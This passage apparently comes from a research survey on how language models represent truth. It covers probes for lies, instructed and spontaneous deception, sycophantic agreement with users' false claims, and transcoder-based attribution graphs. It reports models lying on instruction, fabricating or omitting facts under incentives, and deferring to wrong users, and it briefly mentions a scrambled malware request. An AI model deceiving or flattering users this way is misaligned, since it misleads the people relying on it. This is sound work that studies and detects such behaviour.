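Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, are more optimistic. They count an internal state as a belief if it tracks the truth (accuracy), affects what the model does (use), fits with the model's other beliefs (coherence) and works the same way across subjects (uniformity). They trained probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. Large models tracked the truth well, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. Training on diverse data gave directions that were consistent across subjects. Results were most encouraging for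 single heads, in line with *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), where probes on head outputs consistently beat probes on the whole residual stream.

In both studies, diverse training data produced a broadly useful direction. Their steering results are harder to compare, because steering can reliably change a model's behaviour without improving its preference for correct answers.

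### Whether the signal survives an instruction to lie

A truth direction is most useful for tracing an override if it still marks the false answer as false while the model gives it. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The models labeled statements "True" or "False" under a neutral prompt, a truthful one, and a deceptive one that told them to assess the statement incorrectly. On affirmative statements, Llama was right 97% of the time under the truthful prompt and 10% under the deceptive one, while Gemma was right 98% and 16% of the time. Both followed the deceptive instruction less consistently when the statement contained a negation.

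Long and colleagues then trained probes to predict the instructed answer from the residual stream at the last token before the reply. Accuracy was high under all three prompts, peaking around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. They infer that the factual signal remains when the model is told to lie and that later layers only raise the logit of the opposite word, but they acknowledge that probes can't prove this causally.

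The inference does not follow from the probe results. Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is always the reverse of the truth, so a probe for the instructed answer is also a truth probe with its labels swapped. It would succeed equally well whether the stream contained a surviving judgement about the statement or only the coming answer. Long and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each prompt, so the probes' accuracies do not show that one direction works for all three prompts.

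Training a probe under the truthful prompt and testing it under the deceptive one would distinguish these possibilities. For a model that always obeys, the predictions are:

| What the stream encodes | Accuracy at predicting the instructed answer, trained and tested under the deceptive prompt | Accuracy at predicting the truth, trained under the truthful prompt and tested under the deceptive one |
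|---|---|---|
| Only whether the statement is true | High | High |
| Only the coming answer | High | Near zero |
| Both | High | Depends on which one the probe picked up |

When the flip happens also depends on which interpretation is correct. If the probes detect the answer the model is about to give, the model has already reversed it by layer 14 of 32 in Llama, and there is no late change to explain. If they detect the truth, the reversal comes after that layer. The first interpretation is a real possibility because Long and colleagues probe the stream at a position that corresponds to the last prompt token, where Marks and Tegmark found the coming answer. Cases in which the model disobeys would also help distinguish the two interpretations, since its answer then differs from the one the prompt asked for.

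The dishonest-person data of Ying and colleagues provide a partial test. The labels are reversed, so probes that still followed literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and those that followed the user's expectation would have one near 1. The observed value of about 0.55 fits neither, which suggests that the instruction disturbs the ordinary truth signal in some way.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception side by side

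Luikham compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every system prompt contained a scenario and a fact, and the user asked about that fact. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit the truth. In the spontaneous set, the scenario only gave the model an incentive to deceive. Luikham labeled the instructed responses according to their prompts and used GPT-4.1 Mini to classify the spontaneous ones as honest or deceptive.

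Luikham calculated a deception direction for each setting as a difference in means. Averaged over the response tokens, the instructed and spontaneous directions at layer 35 had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. Two unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0.011, so instructed and spontaneous deception seem to have something in common in this model. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, so a large part of each direction is not shared.

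Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way round. On instructed responses, probes trained on spontaneous ones had a balanced accuracy of 0.980, compared with 1.000 for a probe trained on instructed ones. On spontaneous responses, probes trained on instructed ones reached 0.893, compared with 0.934 for those trained on spontaneous ones. When they also had to tell fabrication from omission, probes trained on instructed responses recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained on it generalises better, or that its noisier labels discourage the probe from relying on quirks of one setting. The way the labels were made supports the second explanation, because a probe can score perfectly on the instructed set by detecting the instruction,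 but on the spontaneous set it has to find something related to the response.

Steering showed a different asymmetry. The table gives the average deception scores, from 0 to 100, that GPT-4.1 Mini assigned when Luikham subtracted or added directions taken from the last token of the prompt. In the instructed rows, Luikham subtracted the directions on prompts that ask for deception and added them on prompts that ask for honesty.

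| Prompts | No steering | Instructed direction, subtracted / added | Spontaneous direction, subtracted / added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 / 84.8 | 3.6 / 45.9 |
| Spontaneous, omission | 49.7 | 17.4 / 75.5 | 14.0 / 87.8 |
| Instructed, fabrication | 92.8 if told to deceive, 0.0 if told to be honest | 6.9 / 78.3 | 37.8 / 22.4 |
| Instructed, omission | 80.2 if told to deceive, 1.1 if told to be honest | 14.3 / 82.1 | 40.2 / 80.9 |

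Instructed directions were generally stronger, most clearly for fabrication, but for omission under spontaneous prompts, the spontaneous direction was slightly better at both suppressing and inducing deception. An instructed direction taken from the end of the prompt is the average difference between prompts that request deception and prompts that request honesty. Adding it may therefore have much the same effect as adding the request itself. That would explain its strength even if it has no special connection to how the model deceives unprompted.

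Few scenarios produced spontaneous fabrication without steering, so Luikham also counted how many of those responses became honest with steering. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of them honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86% honest, but subtracting random directions of the same size made 35% honest on average. Subtracting any large vector seems to disrupt some fabrications, so only the excess over 35% is evidence for a deception direction.

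A probe trained and tested on the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to reply, detected spontaneous deception with a balanced accuracy of 0.530, barely above chance. Whether the model will deceive may not be determined at that point, and may instead depend on a randomly sampled early word of the reply, as Shkolnikov's work on sampling would suggest. The better result on response tokens would then partly reflect the deceptive text already in the model's context.

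A linear probe can miss information that is present, though. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a linear probe predicted the final multiple-choice answer of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing, with 32% accuracy. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, reached 88% on the same task. A linear probe at a single token could likewise miss a signal spread over the scenario in Luikham's prompts. Directions taken from that token steered spontaneous deception, so the activity there has some effect on the outcome even though the linear probe failed.

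These results all come from one author's work on one model, using scenarios written by GPT-5 mini. On 120 responses that Luikham labelled by hand, GPT-4.1 Mini's labels matched Luikham's 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% of the time for omission.

### Reading a state and controlling behaviour

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar split in a simpler case. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the invented names from the real ones with an AUROC of 1.000. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

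They then compared directions for detecting an invented name with a direction for refusing to answer. The refusal direction was the difference between the output matrix's rows for words such as "cannot" and its rows for words such as "Yes". A detection direction built the same way, from cautious and confident opening words, had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction (an angle of about 83°), and one built as a difference in means had a cosine of −0.06. The difference-in-means direction separated invented from real names perfectly, but adding it to the stream made the model fabricate more.

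When Galeone and colleagues deleted the component along the hand-built detection direction, the model's next-word prediction hardly changed. For "Norlandia", the model still predicted "Nor" with a probability of about 99%. Copying the name from the question has a far larger effect on the output than the signal that the name is invented.

The small cosine is weaker evidence than this. The word lists used to build the detection and refusal directions by hand overlap: "I" is on the favoured side of both, "The" is on the opposed side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. Other words would probably have given a somewhat different angle. Galeone and colleagues also found that the angle does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. It is easy to control whether Gemma puts code markers around its JSON output, yet independently built detection and control directions for this behaviour are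 also nearly at right angles. Llama-3.2-1B has almost the same geometry as Gemma and refused every question about an invented thing.

The hand-built detection direction cut fabrication from about 70% to 40%. Adding a version rotated 15° towards refusal raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one wrong refusal in 55 real questions. But Galeone and colleagues did not test the unrotated direction on those questions. In an earlier trial with 20 invented names, the model refused 85% of the time with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one, a difference of one response.

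Some signals that can be used to detect truth in a model also affect what the model does. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that a model's internal belief about an answer causally influences whether it takes that answer back. Researchers therefore have to test whether each truth signal affects the behaviour they are studying.

### Confounds in a truth probe

Likely text is often true, so a truth probe may only measure how likely a statement is. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text. Negation can reverse this correlation. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false. The correlation was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated Spanish translations, so a probe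 that measured likelihood would tend to score false statements above true ones in these sets. Marks and Tegmark also built a set of non-factual texts that end in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token. If a probe trained on those texts can separate true statements from false ones as well as the truth probe does, the truth probe may be measuring likelihood.

When the model is about to write "True" or "False", a probe may detect the coming word instead of the truth of the statement. Marks and Tegmark avoided this problem by collecting activity for their probes on bare statements, with no question to answer. In an experiment that needs an answer, the researcher can ask "Is this statement true?" in half the prompts and "Is this statement false?" in the other half. "Yes" is then the correct answer for true statements in the first half and for false statements in the second, so a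 probe that detects the coming word will fail when trained on one half and tested on the other.

The wording of an instruction is the hardest thing to separate from deception itself. Long and colleagues found that, compared with a neutral prompt, the deceptive prompt changed the model's features much more than the truthful prompt did, especially in early and middle layers. But the deceptive prompt also contains "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", and features for those words would be active whatever the model went on to do. One check is to train a classifier on the words alone. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) did this for a probe that separates coherent statements from altered versions of them. Classifiers that used only word patterns, character patterns or length had balanced accuracies between 0.49 and 0.54, which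 is close to chance, so simple differences in wording or length would not explain a much higher score from a probe on the same statements.

That check works only if the prompt's wording does not reveal the label. The wording always reveals it when one prompt says "be honest" and the other says "be deceptive". The researcher then needs an honest prompt that also contains words about deception, such as "The user is dishonest and deceptive, and often assesses statements incorrectly. Answer truthfully." If the probe classifies the true answers to this prompt as lies, it has learned to recognise words about deception.

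## Locating the components that turn a known truth into a false answer

Even a well-tested truth signal only shows what a model represents as true. To explain a false answer, a researcher also has to find the components that lead the model to output something different. Researchers have mostly looked for them among the attention heads, because only attention can carry a user's opinion, or an instruction to lie, from the words of the prompt to the position where the answer begins.

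Researchers usually start by finding the layer at which the false answer overtakes the true one. They then patch or ablate components around that layer and rank them by their effect on the answer. Finally, they use path patching to test individual connections between the highest-ranked components.

### Watching the answer form

The first step relies on the logit lens, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. With rₖ for the residual stream at the last token after layer k, the lens computes

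pₖ = softmax(W · norm(rₖ))

where W is the output matrix, norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training, but it only picks up information that already points towards particular output words.

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) applied the lens to models that copy mistakes from their prompts. They gave the models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task in which every label was wrong in a consistent way, such as "negative" for every positive film review and "positive" for every negative one. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, accuracy in the early layers was about the same with incorrect examples as with correct ones. The two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset, and accuracy with incorrect examples then declined. Removing everything after layer 16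 raised this accuracy from 37% to 48%, averaged over 14 datasets. Removing only the attention heads in those layers worked just as well, while removing only the MLPs had almost no effect. Halawi and colleagues found that some late heads attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. Removing five of these heads closed 39% of the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect examples.

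Halawi and colleagues conjecture that the model knows the right answer but imitates the wrong one. Their figures support this only in part. When GPT-J stops at layer 16, it is right 64% of the time with correct examples and 48% with incorrect ones, so 16 points of the final 28-point gap are already present. In the later drop from 48% to 37%, the model may be reversing right answers it had formed, but many of the other missing right answers may never have formed. In the larger GPT-NeoX, removing the late layers raised accuracy by less than one point, within the margin of error. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a later study of how models pick up a rule from examples, used path patching to identify two further groups of heads involved in handling false examples, which complicates the explanation based on a few copying heads.

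### Heads that carry an instruction to lie

In 2023, Campbell and colleagues extended this approach to lies that a model is told to tell. They used only statements that a much smaller model could judge confidently, so that LLaMA-2-70b-chat would rarely be wrong out of ignorance. They trained probes on the outputs of single attention heads under an honest prompt and tested them under a lying one, which can separate a signal for truth from a signal for the answer the model is about to give. In the early and middle layers, a fair number of probes transferred well, with accuracies of up to 90%. After about layer 23, many did far worse than chance, with accuracies as low as 10%. We would expect this pattern if the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then reverses the result.

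To find the components responsible, Campbell and colleagues copied the outputs of attention heads from the honest run into the lying run, five layers at a time, at the last 25 tokens. Copying layers 19 to 23 had the largest effect, raising accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then repeated the copying for these layers, leaving out a different head each time. Accuracy fell for only 46 of the heads left out, or 0.9% of those in the model. Copying just these 46 gave 83% accuracy on the full set of scientific facts, compared with 64% for all five layers, possibly because some of the other heads push the answer the wrong way.

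Campbell and colleagues had chosen the heads using 50 statements and one pair of prompts. With a different lying prompt, patching the same heads gave at least 89% accuracy on all six topics. With a prompt telling the model to manipulate its user, accuracy was only 39% on inventions and 37% on chemical elements. Copying activity from the lying run into the honest run was also less reliable. When the prompt asked for answers "in a deceptive manner", patching restored the truth for 98% of statements about companies, but copying the deceptive activity into the honest run left accuracy at 95%, so it was not enough to make the model lie.

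This kind of patching replaces everything that differs between the two runs, so the 46 heads might carry the instruction to lie, the reversed answer, or both.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, tried to separate these stages in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" In a chat model, a few fixed template tokens separate the user's question from the reply. At the question mark, the lens showed "Canberra" with high probability in the late layers. Two tokens later, it showed "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth", and at the last template token it showed "Melbourne". At the positions before the last, the final layer replaced the city with the next template token. Huan and colleagues call this rehearsal. They also saw it when the model told the truth, so rehearsal alone isn't a sign of lying.

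They then set different components to zero and asked a language model to score how convincing the resulting lies were.

| What they removed | Layers where the lies suffered most |
|---|---|
| MLP outputs at the template tokens | about 1–15 |
| Attention from the template tokens to the subject, such as "Australia" | around 10 |
| Attention from the template tokens to the instruction, such as "lie" | around 11–12 |
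| Attention output at the last token | around 13 |

Huan and colleagues infer that the model uses the template tokens as a scratchpad, combining the subject and the instruction there before the last token attends to the result. They found a similar structure in Qwen2.5-7B, mostly in layers 13 to 23. The order of the two middle stages is uncertain because their experiments blocked attention over windows of five layers, and the two effects are only one or two layers apart.

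They also conclude that this use of the template tokens is unique to lying, because removing the same components had little effect on truthful answers. But "Canberra" was already available at the question mark, so a truthful answer may have needed the later tokens less. A fairer comparison would be an instruction to name the country's largest city instead of its capital, which also changes the answer but doesn't ask for a lie.

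Huan and colleagues used a greedy search to look for the smallest set of heads that would stop the lying. They found the head that made the truth most probable when set to zero, kept it at zero, and searched for the next one. On questions that the model normally gets right, setting 12 of its 1,024 heads to zero reduced lying to the rate of ordinary mistakes. With 20 heads at zero, a model that had described Jeff Bezos as a line cook from New Orleans described him as the founder of Amazon.

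The model evidently still had the right answer when it lied. The role of the 12 heads is less clear, because the search would also select a head that only carries the word "lie" to the end of the prompt. If the same heads were also needed for following unrelated instructions, such as an instruction to answer in French, they would be poor candidates for a lying circuit.

### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

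Sycophancy involves no instruction to lie, so the false answer has to come from somewhere else. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a user's belief in a wrong option. At each layer they used the lens to get a logit l for each option, and converted it into a score between 0 and 1:

DS(x) = (lₓ − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores with and without the user's opinion were similar in layers 1 to 10. They diverged in layers 16 to 19, and from about layer 19 the user's option was clearly ahead. The score doesn't show the size of the lead, because the leading option always gets 1, whether its logit is ahead by 0.1 or by 10.

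Wang and colleagues call this a late override of learned knowledge, but they also observe that when the user states an opinion, the model "never establishes a strong preference" for the correct answer. The lens therefore doesn't show later layers reversing a right answer. In their patching experiment, copying the stream from the run without an opinion reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%. However, they copied it at layer 32, the model's last, where the stream contains little more than the answer itself, so the experiment can't show where the opinion took effect.

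In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues offer a different account, based on a better comparison. They used three versions of each question. The first contains no opinion. The second adds a user's belief in a wrong option, for example B when the answer is D. The third contains no opinion but swaps the letters of those two options, so that B is correct. The model answers "B" to both altered versions, but the user's belief causes that answer only in the second.

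Chen and colleagues then copied the last token's stream from the plain run into each of the others, one layer at a time, and measured what share of the gap in logit difference between the two runs this closed. With swapped letters, the share stayed near 0 until it jumped at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which suggests that the last token receives the answer at that point. With the user's opinion, the share began to rise around layer 12, so information about the opinion is present several layers before the model retrieves any answer. The lens misses this information because it isn't yet in the form of an output word.

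Applying the same method to single heads separated them into two groups. Heads before layer 17 had an effect only when the user gave an opinion. Probes could read the user's option from the most important of these "opinion heads", but could read little about the correct answer. Later heads had similar effects with an opinion and with swapped letters (correlation 0.85), so they seem to retrieve whatever answer the model is about to give. Ablating a few opinion heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama with little loss of accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

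Eight of the ten most important opinion heads stayed the same when the questions had no answer letters and the user named a wrong answer in words. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", other heads suppressed the model's original answer and promoted a new one.

If this account is right, the opinion reaches the last token first and redirects the retrieval towards the wrong option, rather than overriding a correct answer that the token has already received. The model may still represent the correct answer elsewhere, for example at the tokens of the correct option, without passing it to the last token. The account also casts doubt on earlier searches for "sycophancy heads", which may have picked out late heads that retrieve any answer, true or false.

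### The claim of a shared circuit

The single-author preprint *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) takes the override account further. It argues that models register a user's mistake even when they sycophantically agree with it, and that the same small set of heads takes part in sycophancy, judging statements and lying on instruction. The study covers twelve open-weight models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

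Pandey ranked the heads by comparing two kinds of prompt for each task. In the sycophancy prompts, a user states a belief about the answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" The belief is wrong in one prompt and right in the other. For what Pandey calls factual lying, the model only has to judge whether a statement is true or false. Each head's score for a task is

w = ‖Wₒ(v̄⁺ − v̄⁻)‖

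where v̄⁺ and v̄⁻ are the averages of what the head has read, at the last token, for the two kinds of prompt, and Wₒ determines how it writes this to the stream. The score is the length of the difference between the two average outputs. In both tasks, a high score means that the head writes something different when the proposed answer is wrong.

For a model with N heads, Pandey took the top √N heads for each task, rounding up, and counted how many appeared in both lists. Two random lists would share about one head. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so each list had 15, and they shared 13. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. The overlap between the heads for instructed lying and those for sycophancy was lower, at 25% to 74% in seven models.

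In path patching on Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections on sycophancy and on true-or-false judgements had a correlation of 0.993. Correlations among all three tasks ranged from 0.973 to 0.996 for the 216 connections they had in common. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, correlations among the three tasks ranged from 0.988 to 0.995. These results are evidence of shared connections, although a few strong connections can produce a high correlation even if the many weak ones differ.

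Pandey compared Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights but newer chat training. Agreement with false claims fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1 and 27 in Llama-3.3. Pandey concludes that the newer training masked the circuit without removing it. Pandey also trained two other models against sycophancy, which cut agreement from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Probes trained on users' right and wrong claims still worked about as well on isolated statements as they had before this training.

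Matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, also involved many of the same heads. But the direction for agreeing with an opinion was almost at right angles to the one for factual correctness, with an absolute cosine below 0.14. By comparison, the sycophancy and true-or-false directions had average cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 within individual heads. Pandey infers that the same heads carry different content for different tasks. However, the opinion and sycophancy directions might well differ even if agreement worked the same way in both cases, because the first compares agreeing with disagreeing and the second compares wrong claims with right ones. The relationship also seems to depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-12B represents factual and opinion sycophancy in a more unified way, while Llama-3.1-8B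 represents them more distinctly.

### Does the model register the error?

Pandey concludes that "the model registers the user is wrong, and agrees anyway." The rival account, which Pandey calls blind agreement, is that a model trained to please its users never detects the error.

The head rankings can't distinguish between the two because they don't compare cases in which the model agrees with cases in which it disagrees. A head that responds to wrong answers would rank highly even in a model that always corrected the user. The overlap shows that similar heads respond to a wrong answer in two types of prompt, but this isn't specific to sycophancy. It also makes it less surprising that the heads persist in Llama-3.3. Newer training may have taught that model to use an error signal better, which would explain both why it agrees less often and why removing the direction now does more harm.

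Pandey's best evidence that the heads affect agreement comes from silencing them, but the results differ sharply between models.

| Model | Agreement with false claims, before and after | True-or-false accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 28% → 81% | 69% → 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 39% | 50% → 50% |

In Gemma, the heads help the model resist a false claim. Silencing them did not make its true-or-false judgements less accurate, so factual evaluation doesn't depend on them. They may carry a verdict from elsewhere in the model to the point where it decides whether to contradict the user. Because the heads reduce agreement with false claims in Gemma, the result is hard to reconcile with Pandey's statement that the heads that detect a false statement also drive agreement with it.

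In Qwen3-8B, silencing the heads had the opposite effect on agreement. We can't conclude anything from the unchanged accuracy. The prompts come in pairs, one true and one false, so a model that always answered "True" would score 50%, the same as chance.

Gemma's 69% accuracy means it misjudges 31% of statements even when nobody is pressing it to agree, and it agrees with 28% of users' false claims. These rates cover all the prompts, not just those about facts the model had been shown to know. Much of its agreement could therefore come from not knowing the facts.

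In the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the shared heads are only weakly sufficient, and they are not necessary. Copying their activity from the run with a correct claim restored about 13% of the difference between the runs, while copying the activity of random heads restored almost none. Replacing the shared heads' outputs with averages had no reliable effect on agreement in either model. Pandey attributes this to redundant routes in large models, which let other components take over. That is plausible, but the results would look much the same if these heads played only a minor part in the behaviour. The overlap also depends on how the heads are ranked. When Pandey ranked them by patching, the top 15 heads for each task had 10 in common in Gemma-2-2B but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

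Pandey also used the logit lens to look for a late override, subtracting the average reading on trials where the model agreed from the average where it disagreed. The difference peaked before the last layer in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, which Pandey interprets as the model reaching the correct answer and then overriding it. But if the agreeing trials also contained the correct answer in the middle layers, the two kinds of trial should look alike there and diverge later. An early peak suggests that they already differ. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference grew until the last layer, with no separate override in the middle.

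Better evidence that models register errors comes from a probe that Pandey trained on Qwen3-8B to distinguish users' wrong claims from their right ones. When tested on isolated statements, it separated false from true with an AUROC of 0.85. The model agreed with every false claim in the held-out set, so the probe can't simply have learned whether the model was about to agree. Some information related to falsehood is evidently present in the model even when it agrees. That information might reflect only how unlikely a wrong answer is as text. The model also doesn't appear to use it when asked whether a statement is true or false, since its answers were at chance.

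This is compatible with the finding by Ying and colleagues that truth probes mostly fail on sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues labelled a response as a lie when the model gave in to the user, whereas Pandey labelled a prompt by whether the user was wrong. A signal can indicate that the user's claim is false without indicating that the model's reply is a lie.

The evidence therefore favours a limited version of Pandey's claim. Some models contain information about the user's error when they agree with the user, so in those cases they are unlikely to have missed the error completely. But neither Pandey nor Wang and colleagues have shown that the model reaches a verdict on the claim and that a later component overrides it. In Chen and colleagues' account, the user's opinion redirects the retrieval, which requires no such verdict. Chen and colleagues asked models for an answer, while Pandey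 asked them whether the user's answer was correct, so both mechanisms could operate in different conversations.

The model may also give a false answer because the prompt has changed its belief. Shapira and colleagues reason that if a false claim has the same effect whether it comes from the user or another source, at least part of the behaviour comes from the model updating on the prompt in general. They also expect that a model that defers to the user without judging the user to be right will respond differently once the user can no longer see its answer. Wang and colleagues found 13.6% more sycophancy on average when an opinion began "I believe" than when the prompt attributed it to a third person. This suggests that who holds the opinion matters, but it doesn't show whether the model defers to gain approval or because it gives the user's word more weight as evidence.

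### What a map of heads leaves open

Ranking the heads shows which ones matter, but not what information they carry. To try to find that out, Pandey applied Gemma's output matrix to the shared direction. One end of the direction favoured words such as "neither", "none" and "nothing", and the other favoured "yes", "yep" and "agreed". The direction could therefore represent falsehood, disagreement with the user, or the word "no" that the model is about to write. To tell which, a researcher would need to separate the features within a head's output.

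Where a head attends also gives a clue to what information it carries. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compares the 32 heads in Gemma-3 whose activity best predicts sycophancy with the 32 whose activity predicts it worst. The best predictors attend mainly to the later part of the dialogue, especially the user's disagreement and the model's own concessions, such as "You are absolutely right". This fits the idea that these heads carry information about social pressure, but they could equally be picking up the new answer that such passages often contain.

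In Pandey's study, the top heads in Gemma-2-2B attended mostly to punctuation and template words, in much the same pattern whether a claim was right or wrong. The heads must therefore have copied information about correctness that was already present at those tokens. Pandey looked for the source of this information in Qwen2.5-72B by ablating 16 MLPs one at a time. Seven of the eight MLPs before the shared heads changed those heads' output when ablated, so many components contribute to the signal. Ablating some later MLPs strongly affected the model's choice between agreeing and disagreeing but barely changed the heads' output along the sycophancy direction. Across all 16 MLPs, the size of the change in the heads' output did not predict the change in behaviour.

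Heads that seem specialised for a behaviour may do only a small part of the computation. In *Gotta Catch them all*, one mode of sycophancy had such heads, but ablating the most important of them together disrupted less than 5% of the layer's causal effect. The rest was spread over heads that other modes also used. A list of heads also leaves out the MLPs that feed them and treats each head as a single unit, although one head can pass on the user's opinion, the topic of the question and the form of the answer at the same time.

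## Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph divides a model's computation on one prompt into units smaller than attention heads. Its main nodes are features that stand in for the MLPs, and its edges show how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. Attention heads are part of the edges rather than nodes, because they carry a feature's contribution from one token to another.

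Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, introduced this version of the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They tested it on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

### Training transcoders

An MLP's neurons are often hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. One suggested reason is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. A transcoder is trained to replace an MLP and computes with features that are easier to interpret. It has a very large number of features, but only a few are active at any one token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used transcoders with 163,840 features per layer to study Qwen-3 models.

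Let xₖ be the vector that the MLP in layer k reads at one token, and mₖ the vector that it adds to the residual stream. A per-layer transcoder approximates mₖ in two steps, apart from constant terms:

zₖ = f(Eₖ · xₖ)

m̂ₖ = Dₖ · zₖ

The encoder Eₖ has one row for each feature, and that row determines what pattern in the stream the feature responds to. The function f sets weak responses to zero, and the results are the features' activations, zₖ. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The decoder Dₖ has one column for each feature. The transcoder multiplies each active feature's column by the feature's activation and adds up the results.

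A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature read the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The approximation for layer k then includes features from every layer j up to k:

m̂ₖ = Σⱼ≤ₖ Dⱼ→ₖ · zⱼ

To train it, researchers run the original model on a large body of text, record what its MLPs read and write, and adjust the encoders and decoders to minimise

L = Σₖ ‖m̂ₖ − mₖ‖² + λ · Σₖ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dₖᵢ‖ · zₖᵢ)

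The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, and the tanh part penalises active features. The vector dₖᵢ consists of all the decoder vectors of feature i in layer k, joined end to end. Since tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature is penalised little more than a moderately active one, and the penalty approximates a count of the active features. Including the length of dₖᵢ prevents training from reducing the penalty merely by making activations tiny and decoder vectors long. λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy, and c sets how quickly the penalty levels off.

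The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, they used up to 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

### Making the substitute exact on one prompt

Replacing every MLP with its transcoder approximation gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. Their best one for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a substitute that gives a different answer half the time can't explain a particular answer. Small errors also build up, because each layer's input includes the errors of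 the layers before it.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and calculate what the transcoder misses at each layer and token:

εₖ = mₖ − m̂ₖ

They then add this difference back as a constant. In the graph, each difference becomes an error node, which can influence later nodes but has no inputs of its own. With the error nodes included, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt.

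This match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because a transcoder that always output zero would match just as exactly, with error nodes supplying the MLPs' entire output. The share of influence that comes from error nodes is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its source.

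Attention and normalisation still make the interactions between features nonlinear. The weights Aᵢⱼ that an attention head gives to different tokens depend on the residual stream, so doubling a feature's activation could change which tokens the head reads from. Normalisation divides each vector by a measure of its size, and that measure depends on everything in the stream at that token.

Ameisen and colleagues solve this by recording the attention weights and the divisors from the original run and holding them fixed. Each head then computes a fixed weighted sum, and normalisation becomes multiplication by a constant. A feature's effect on a later feature's input is now exactly proportional to the earlier feature's activation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that this simplification makes attribution within the substitute easier, but its usefulness also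 depends on how well the substitute approximates the model.

### Computing the edges

The edge from a source s to a target t measures how much the source directly adds to the target's input:

edge(s→t) = zₛ · w(s→t)

The activation zₛ is how strongly the source is active on this prompt. The linear weight w(s→t) is how much the target's input changes for each unit of that activation. With per-layer transcoders, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, the weight breaks down into a decoder, a frozen Jacobian and an encoder:

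w(s→t) = dₛᵀ · J · eₜ

The decoder vector dₛ is what the source writes to the stream. The encoder vector eₜ is the pattern the target responds to. The Jacobian J is a matrix that describes how a change to the stream at the source's layer and token affects the stream at the target's layer and token, with the attention weights, the divisors and the outputs of the MLPs in between held fixed.

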